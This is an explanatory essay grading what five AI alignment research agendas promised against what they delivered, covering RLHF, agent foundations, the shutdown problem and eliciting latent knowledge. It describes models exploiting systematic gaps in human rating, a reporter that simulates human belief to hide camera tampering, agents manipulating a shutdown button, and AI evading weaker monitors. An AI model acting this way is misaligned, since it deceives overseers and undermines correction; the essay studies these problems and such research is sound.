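# What the main technical AI alignment agendas promised and what they delivered

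## What are the five agendas, and how can their record be judged?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. It became a research field in the 2010s, drawing on computer science, mathematical logic and philosophy. Most people in the field work within an agenda, meaning a research programme with a stated goal, a preferred method and people who pursue it over years. There are many agendas, and Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety used about 800 links to cover the field in 2025. Five agendas have run long enough to compare what they promised with what they produced: agent foundations, eliciting latent knowledge, scalable oversight and debate, mechanistic interpretability that aims at a full inventory of a model, and adversarial robustness.

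Researchers have defined "alignment" in different ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) asks how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system that carried out a cruel user's wishes would meet the first definition but not the second. The first is more modest and much easier to test, which is probably why most work on present-day systems has adopted it.

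### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions. In the first stage, the network receives an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. No step in this process measures whether the text is helpful or true. A web page that opens with a question may go on to list ten more, so a model that predicts well may respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a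 different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The second stage is typically reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these examples on some 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Third, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of human raters, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

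The arithmetic of the reward model is older. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, with people comparing video clips of one or two seconds. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to behaviour A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

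Two clips with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater picks at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

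The result is an estimate of human approval, so everything afterwards depends on whose approval it is and how well that approval tracks what people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values more broadly.

### Why supervision gets harder

Approval is easiest to trust when the rater could have done the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by difficulty, starting with those a person can demonstrate, such as sorting images or picking up a block with a robot gripper. Next come tasks that nobody can perform, but where people can still recognise success. In 2017, simulated robots learned a backflip this way from about an hour of feedback. For still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right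 even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle.

They compared the two lower rungs with P and NP, two classes of problems from the theory of computation. P is roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is roughly those whose answers it can check quickly. RLHF requires answers that a person can at least check. Above the second rung, people can still rate answers, but their ratings are no longer evidence of quality.

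Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* illustrates what may follow with a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn to give answers that earn high marks while knowing they are flawed. Let R be the reward used in training and R* the reward a perfect judge would give. Random errors in R tend to average out over many examples, but systematic errors do not, and a model that can predict the gap between R and R* can raise its score by exploiting it. Suppose the people who review a model's code always overlook one kind of security hole. Training will reward code with the hole as much as sound code, and more if the hole makes the program faster. Further testing by the same people will not reveal the problem, because they will overlook the hole again.

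### The five agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced the agent foundations agenda in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote it, held that even extensive testing could not justify confidence in a system smarter than its makers. Before anyone built such a system, they wanted a mathematical account of how it should reason, make decisions and accept correction.

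Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where humans cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit whose announcement describes it as working towards alignment "in the worst case". They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Some plans tamper with the camera. The system must somehow account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, so it contains that information. The problem is how to train the system to report it.

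Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. In 2018, Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed one such method, called debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each system's reward depends on winning. The method relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

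Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI made the case for it in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), based on their work with image classifiers. Its most ambitious branch concerns features, which are directions in a network's activations that represent a recognisable property of the input or of the computation. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, raised the hope of listing every feature in a model to show that no dangerous one is present or active, an aim called enumerative safety.

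Work on adversarial robustness began with *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and the agenda is to build models that withstand them. The problem now includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer what it would normally refuse, and Anthropic adds the case of a sophisticated AI system that tries to get past a weaker AI monitor. This work resembles ordinary computer security, and it bears on alignment because a system that does what people intend only until someone tries to make it fail is not reliably doing what they intend.

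### From promise to grade

Defenders of each agenda can cite a long list of papers, while critics can reply that the original problem remains, and both may be right. It is fairer to judge each agenda against the goals stated in its own founding or planning documents, and to give the date of those documents.

The date of an agenda document matters because the wording can change between versions. In MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the opening of the agenda calls it "necessary" to gain a solid theoretical understanding of why confidence in a system is justified. The later version, which MIRI titled "Agent Foundations" in 2016, uses "important" instead, which changes a precondition into a recommendation.

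Founding documents also tend to hedge, and the hedges are part of the promise. Soares and Fallenstein thought progress on their problems likely, found it "less clear whether they can be fully solved", and accepted a risk that early work would turn out to be irrelevant. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate would require extensive testing and analysis before anyone could trust it. A critic who quotes the ambition without the hedge is attacking a promise that nobody made. (A defender who remembers only the hedge has the opposite problem, since nobody raises money or recruits colleagues on the strength of a hedge.)

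An agenda's final aim is the result that would let its members stop, and a milestone is an intermediate result they expect on the way, sometimes by a set date. The ELK report has both. Its final aim, which has no deadline, is a training strategy for which Christiano and colleagues cannot think of any counterexample despite trying hard. Its milestone was to be well on the way, by the end of 2022, to solving the problem or, failing that, to understanding what makes it hard, which they hoped to achieve.

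The second half of that milestone counts a negative result as success. This is reasonable, because researchers who know why an approach must fail can stop trying it. But it also makes the milestone fairly easy to reach, and an agenda can reach it without getting any closer to its final aim.

An agenda that sets no deadline for its final aim can't be late, so outsiders can't tell whether it will reach that aim later or never. Agent foundations is a partial exception. Soares and Fallenstein gave no year, but they said that theoretical understanding "comes first", before the AI systems are built. In effect, their deadline is whenever other people build those systems.

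The record of what an agenda delivered should list by-products separately. A by-product is a useful result that the agenda had not stated as a goal. Almost any group of capable people will produce something useful in ten years, so if by-products counted towards the goal, hardly any agenda could fall short. Ignoring them, though, would leave out some of the best work.

Each goal gets one of four grades. It is *reached* if the results match it as written, and *partly reached* if they match a substantial part of it, or all of it under narrower conditions than the document set. Otherwise, it is *not reached but still pursued* if people still work towards the original goal, and *withdrawn or replaced* if they dropped it or put another in its place.

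This scheme favours modest goals. A group earns the top grade if it promises a better benchmark and builds one, but not if it promises a theory of rational agency and gets a third of the way there. So a grade measures how closely the results matched the promise, and is little guide to whether the work was worth doing.

### A worked case: Hilbert's programme

David Hilbert's programme in mathematics is an example we can judge with a century of hindsight. In the 1920s, after paradoxes had been found in set theory, Hilbert wanted to put mathematics beyond doubt. He proposed to write all of it as a formal system, with explicit axioms and mechanical rules of inference, and then to prove that the rules could never produce a contradiction. The proof was to use only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which no sceptic could reasonably reject. That was the final aim, and it had no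 deadline. The milestones were consistency proofs for smaller systems, and Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann found some for restricted forms of arithmetic.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about consistent formal systems that contain ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. The first is that any such system can neither prove nor disprove some statements of arithmetic. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. The second theorem was the bigger problem for Hilbert's plan to prove all of mathematics consistent by elementary methods. Those methods are usually understood to be a small part of arithmetic. If the whole of arithmetic cannot prove arithmetic consistent, a small part of it cannot either, let alone prove all of mathematics consistent.

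Hilbert maintained in 1934 that Gödel had shown only that elementary methods must be used more sharply. Others changed the goal. Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936 using a principle that arithmetic itself cannot prove, a form of induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. Proof theory, which Hilbert had created for his programme, became a lasting discipline that studies, among other things, how strong a principle is needed to prove each formal system consistent.

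Hilbert's milestones were partly reached. His final aim was unreachable as stated, so its grade is "withdrawn or replaced", regardless of what Hilbert thought. The discipline of proof theory counts as a by-product. Gödel's theorems are the negative result, and mathematicians now value them more than they would the proof Hilbert wanted.

Alignment research has rarely produced an answer as clear as Gödel's, so judging its record depends more on interpreting documents. Interpretability researchers set the aim of a full inventory two years after the agenda's founding paper. The founding paper on adversarial robustness reported a weakness but didn't set a research programme, so that agenda's goals have to be taken from later work.

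| Agenda | Founding document | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (original title: *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*) | 2014 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Christiano and colleagues, *Eliciting latent knowledge* | 2021 |
| Scalable oversight and debate | Irving and colleagues, *AI safety via debate* | 2018 |
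| Mechanistic interpretability | Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In*; for the full inventory, Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition* | 2020; 2022 |
| Adversarial robustness | Szegedy and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* | 2013 |

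## Did agent foundations produce the theory it set out to find?

Agent foundations researchers wanted to finish the theory before anyone built a superintelligent machine. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) posed three challenges. The first was to build an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that reliably pursues the goals people give it. The second was to specify beneficial goals formally. The third was to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, because the first version will contain mistakes.

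Soares and Fallenstein distrusted testing partly because of a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used tracks on the board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulated circuit board would never have revealed this trick. Soares and Fallenstein expected a system smarter than its makers to find many more such tricks, so they wanted to know exactly what problem the system was supposed to solve and why anyone should expect it to succeed. The agenda was about the first question, since the second had to wait until there was a system to examine.

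Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move the way each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. Building the full tree is infeasible, but a programmer who knows which ideal a shortcut approximates has some reason to trust the shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general, so an algorithm too slow to run could still count as a success by their standards.

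They chose six topics. Four concern how a reliable agent would reason:

- **Realistic world models:** how to model a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** what makes an action the best one available.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to handle doubt about facts that already follow from what one knows.
- **Vingean reflection** (after the novelist Vernor Vinge): how to reason about agents smarter than oneself, including one's own successors.

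The other two are corrigibility (an agent's openness to correction and shutdown) and value learning (the problem of learning the operators' goals from data).

The documents differ on how far these problems were prerequisites. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, said they "must be solved" before anyone could build reliably aligned systems. Soares and Fallenstein were more careful. They expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later work, and picked topics that people could not safely delegate to those systems. Corrigibility is the obvious example, since it would be foolish to rely on a system with reasons to deceive its makers to work out how to prevent deception. For decision theory and logical uncertainty, they asked only that people understand the obstacles well enough to justify confidence in whatever system would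 finish the theories.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action achieves its goal G. It considers building a faster and cleverer successor that uses the same system T and follows the same rule, which seems about as safe as a successor could be.

The parent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because a parent that could predict them all would already be as clever as its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013. The parent therefore needs a general argument, and there seems to be an easy one:

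1. The successor takes an action b only if it has proved in T that b achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So if the successor takes b, then b achieves G.

Step 2 is where this breaks down. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent needs T to prove □φ → φ whenever φ has the form "b achieves G". But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic,

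$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only when it can already prove φ outright.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an assumption. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that T together with "not φ" is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. "Not φ" must therefore contradict T, which means that T proves φ.

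So the parent can take step 2 only for actions it has already checked itself, and it was trying to avoid checking them all. A system that could prove all of its own proofs sound would be inconsistent, because applying Löb's theorem with "0 = 1" in place of φ would give a proof that 0 = 1. The parent could instead use a stronger system than its successor, by adding to T an axiom that T's proofs are sound. This works for one generation, but the successor then has to give its own successor a system weaker than T, and after enough generations the system is too weak to be useful.

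Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practical agents will not run on formal proof. But they replied that much the same obstacles had appeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic, and that people already use formal verification where failure is unacceptable, as in autopilot software. Even so, the obstacle applies to one idealised kind of agent, which decides what to do by searching for proofs, and no language model works that way.

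### A market in mathematical statements

The agenda got its best result on logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require anyone to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a perfect probabilistic reasoner would then have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed it.

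Their solution treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner is 75 per cent confident in the sentence that day. A slow process publishes theorems, much as a community of mathematicians would. Traders place orders based on the prices and the date. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

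To decide whether a trader is beating the market, take its total holdings on day n and value them in every possible world (every assignment of true and false to the sentences) that the theorems published so far do not rule out. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the trader's daily orders, this gives the set

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with the theorems of day } n \,\right\}$$

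A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor is any market that no efficient trader exploits.

It follows that the price of every theorem in a logical inductor must approach $1. If a price stayed at 90 cents after the theorem's proof appeared, a trader who bought one share a day would gain 10 cents a day with no further risk. Every price must also eventually settle, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could earn 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The trader in the proof never holds more than one share. If it bought 10, then 100, then 1,000 before selling, its possible losses would be unlimited, and it would not count as exploiting the market. By similar arguments, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large n, provided that the digits are hard to predict.

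Self-referential sentences were harder to price. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, everyone should buy it at 49 cents, because it is true, and sell it at 50, because it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues required each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

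Continuity also makes the algorithm possible. Each day it pools a growing list of traders into one "trading firm", with weights that keep the firm's total possible loss finite. It then looks for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and these prices prevent that.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from reasoning of this kind. They built the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. At least one of the other five, becoming certain of every general law whose instances are all true, is impossible for any computable reasoner that is consistent in the limit.

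They also called the algorithm "ultimately impractical", for good reasons. It must simulate ever more traders, and it cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can compute how long that is. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. One could then settle whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. An unprovable sentence must eventually miss one, because its price settles below $1. No algorithm can decide provability in general, so no such program exists, and today's price on an open conjecture comes with no guarantee.

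None of this disqualifies logical induction by the standard of Shannon's chess player. But it has not been followed by practical programs, as the chess player was. Ten years later, no widely used AI system relies on an approximation of a logical inductor to reason, and there is still no agreed way to make such an approximation.

The result also partly avoids the Löbian obstacle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, notes that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". They expect their later beliefs to be better than their present ones, and they avoid the paradox because their trust is a matter of degree and doesn't require proof. But this is trust in their own future beliefs about mathematics. Logical inductors take no actions, so they cannot settle the 2014 problem,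 which was about trusting what a smarter agent will do.

### The rest of the list

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction covers every computable world and gives more weight to simpler ones, but it places the predictor outside the world it predicts. A real agent is part of its world and too small to hold a complete model of it. Soares and Fallenstein asked for a version of the theory for such agents. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano took a step towards it with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The device avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. It allows agents to model each other as equals without an infinite regress, and in 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used it to show that such agents can learn to play close to an equilibrium in games against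 one another. This handles worlds that contain other agents, but there is still no satisfactory theory of an agent that is made of the same material as its surroundings and can be damaged or rewritten by them.

The agenda's second question about world models was how an agent could find what its goal refers to in its model. Suppose an agent's goal is to make diamond, which its programmers defined as an arrangement of atoms, and the agent then discovers that physics is quantum mechanical. It would need a way to tell what counts as diamond in its new model. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification, and it remained unsolved throughout MIRI's years on the agenda.

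The hard part of decision theory is working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the copy will do whatever the agent does, although neither can physically affect the other. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it. A better theory would have to specify what follows if we suppose that a deterministic program outputs something it does not in fact output, and how far the same reasoning extends to near-copies.

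The best-known result here uses Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor, to show that two unrelated programs can trust each other. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and let φ be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This means □φ → φ holds, and the programs' code is enough to prove it. By Löb's theorem φ is then provable, and both cooperate. This result can't count as something the agenda delivered, since the 2014 document already cites it, but Andrew Critch extended it in 2016 to programs with limited resources for finding proofs.

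Yudkowsky and Soares followed in 2017 with functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of every copy of its own decision procedure. They had no general method for working out what would happen if that output were different, and there still isn't one. Without such a method, proof-based agents can fail absurdly. In their 2018 series *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Garrabrant gave the example of an agent that may take either $5 or $10. It happens to find a proof that if it took the $10 it would get nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true.

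Corrigibility has a compact test case, the shutdown problem. The task is to design preferences such that an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, yet has no wish to cause or prevent the pressing. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined one proposal in 2015. Let U_N be the agent's ordinary payoff and U_S its payoff for shutting down, and set

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + c & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

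where c is a correction that makes the two cases equally attractive in advance. The agent then has no reason to fight over the button. It also has no reason to keep the button working, or to build the same behaviour into other machines it makes. The 2015 authors left the problem open. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button. He proposed dropping one of the conditions, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, and with colleagues trained small agents along these lines in simple grid worlds. This is a narrow result, but it is one of the few places where work on the 2014 list has reached a trained system.

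Soares and Fallenstein worried that a system trained on pictures of happy people might fill the world with smiling animatronics, and they wanted value-learning systems that notice such ambiguities and ask about them. They also hoped to extract preferences from a model of the human operator. The most important theorem on value learning, which Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018, is negative. It shows that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if the observer favours simple explanations. The observer also needs assumptions about how people go wrong. Meanwhile AI companies adopted RLHF, which trains models to win human approval without trying to separate people's preferences from their mistakes.

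### MIRI leaves the field

MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere while most of the problems on the 2014 list were still open. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) dated the start of its focus on agent foundations to 2013 and its shift to "engineering-heavy" alignment research to 2017. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, appeared during that second period. It recast most of the 2014 topics as consequences of a single fact, that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. The paper described the problems better than the original list had, but it didn't solve any of them.

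In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default, because it worried that insights into intelligence might also help others build dangerous systems sooner. Outsiders therefore cannot assess the unpublished results. Two years later Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", referring to the newer research directions rather than agent foundations. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

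MIRI made a larger break in 2023, when it put policy and public communication first, hoping for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to build frameworks for safety standards. MIRI announced in its newsletter a new research team for the technical side of AI governance. The agent foundations team left MIRI during 2024.

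MIRI (2024) said it retreated because alignment research, its own included, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It was not short of money. At the end of that year it reported reserves for just over two years, more than it had usually held when it ran fundraisers. According to the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to an even stronger view, that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Soares had concluded that nobody would solve the problems of his 2014 agenda in time, although he had not found a proof that they were insoluble, as Gödel did for Hilbert's program.

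Small groups and individuals now do this work, and some of it is good. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem that bears directly on ontology identification. Suppose two agents predict the same data equally well but explain it with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell proved that one agent's variable can always be translated into the other's terms if the parts of the data are independent of each other once the variable's value is fixed, and if that value can be recovered even when any one part is missing. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. The theorem does not show that a network uses such a variable to represent diamonds or anything else people care about.

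Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel work on agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. Such an agent keeps sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst member of each. In 2025 they proved limits on how much the agent loses while it learns. Also in 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent is built, so it covers neural networks.

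### Can the theory still help?

One defence of the agenda is that it was meant to remove confusion, never to apply directly to real systems. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, recalls that in 2015 Soares described the guiding question as what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, and that in 2018 Yudkowsky warned against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to applications. On this view, the agenda has done fairly well. For example, "a reliable agent should trust its own reasoning" used to sound like a platitude, but researchers now know that one version of it is impossible while another is achievable.

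That is a real gain, but it falls short of the goal stated in the 2014 document, which was justified confidence in an actual system. A programme whose only goal is to reduce confusion can hardly fail, because there is always some left to reduce.

One reader immediately objected to putting theory first. Commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed, and thought the two would have to evolve together. This reader has mostly been right. Companies built language models without a theory of rational agency, and the safety methods in everyday use came from experimenting on those models.

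Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and has since taken up agent foundations, thinks people drew the wrong lesson from this. He says both MIRI and its critics assumed that understanding intelligence would be useful mainly for building an aligned system from scratch, so it looked pointless once neural networks became the dominant approach. In his view, they overlooked the possibility that people could use that understanding to align a network someone else had built without it.

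Ngo's logic is sound, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues is the kind of result his argument needs, since it applies to systems that nobody designed with the theory in mind. But the theorem is about capability and offers no way to determine what an agent wants. One early contributor, whom the paper on cooperation through Löb's theorem credits with its main result, was much less optimistic in 2026, saying that the field has little connection to the alignment of the AI systems now being developed and that its appeal is mathematical and philosophical. This seems right as a description of the present. Ngo's case is about what the theory might yet do, and it will remain a hope until someone uses a result from agent foundations to change or verify the goals of a large trained network.

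Logical uncertainty, taken alone, is graded *partly reached*. The goal in the 2014 document was a satisfactory way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a limited reasoner could approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues found one, but it has no usable guarantee of speed. The other five problems have partial results and no accepted solution. MIRI has dropped the agenda's final aim, but other researchers have not, so that aim is graded *not reached but still pursued*.

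## Has anyone solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Agent foundations left ontology identification unsolved, and in 2021 ARC posed a version of the problem for neural networks. ARC described the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's, and called it closely related to ontology identification. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assumed that ordinary training had already produced a capable model and asked how to get honest answers from it, so this version does not require anyone to design an intelligent system from first principles.

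### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by running the SmartVault, a building with too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

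Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. The videos look the same, so people approve of both. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that got around all of them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use the information about the screen already inside the predictor, so that safety would not depend on adding sensors faster than the system could find ways around them.

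So they add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it on cases they fully understand, for instance ones where a weak AI system runs the vault so clumsily that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will then answer honestly in cases nobody understands.

The trouble is that two very different reporters do perfectly on the training cases. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Write z for the predictor's internal state, v(z) for the video it predicts, T for the translation into human terms, and H for what a person concludes from a video. Then

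$$T(z) = H(v(z)) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the training set}$$

and training has no reason to prefer one to the other. They differ only where the camera fools people, which is exactly where anyone would need the reporter. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, things get worse, because the simulator copies the mistake and outscores the honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that would "work no matter how far we scale up our models", whatever those models learned. They feared that a method suited to human-level systems might fail soon after models passed that level, with little warning and no time to find another. The solution also had to add only a little to the cost of training the model without it. They called themselves tentatively optimistic. Christiano put the chance that a solution that works even in the worst case exists at perhaps 50 per cent,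 and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

### Proposal and counterexample

The research took the form of a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker's world can be unlikely as long as it is possible. In most rounds, the predictor and the humans both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which each depends on some of the others. Nobody expected a real AI system to reason this neatly, but a strategy meant to work for every predictor has to work for this one.

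The first proposals improved the training data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that checks for every trick a human could have thought of. AI assistants could teach the operator new science, so that the operator could devise more tricks. But training a large network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that also gives people that understanding, so the network may still know things that would be impractical to teach people.

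The later proposals therefore left the data unchanged and penalised some property of the dishonest reporter. One proposal was to penalise complexity, because a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a translator is more like a dictionary. The breaker's answer is that the simulator's size, S, depends only on the human model and so stays constant, while the dictionary's size, D(n), grows with the size n of the predictor's model, with no obvious limit. An AI system that represents the world as fields and particles needs a long chain of definitions to get to "there are two people in the room". Once D(n) exceeds S, the penalty favours the simulator.

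Penalising computation time works better, because a translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to infer the human's beliefs from the video afresh. But this helps only if the training cases include reasoning problems that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator, and it isn't clear that they would. Neither could decode an encrypted message in the video, for example. If the human side of the reasoning is easy enough, the simulator again needs a roughly fixed amount of computation, while the translator needs more as the predictor grows, so the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample the least discouraging and left open whether a clever dataset could get around it.

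A third penalty grows with each step of the predictor's computation that the reporter waits for. It is meant to favor a translator, which can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, over a simulator, which needs the predicted video that comes at the end. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. At the moment of tampering, it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are bound to think so will finish sooner than the honest one, so the penalty favors a version of the simulator it was meant to catch.

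After several more rounds, Christiano and colleagues had no surviving strategy, but they thought some of their techniques could handle the simplest form of the problem. They were also no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest open to outsiders. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, with $70,000 going to eight of them. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals over the whole contest. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

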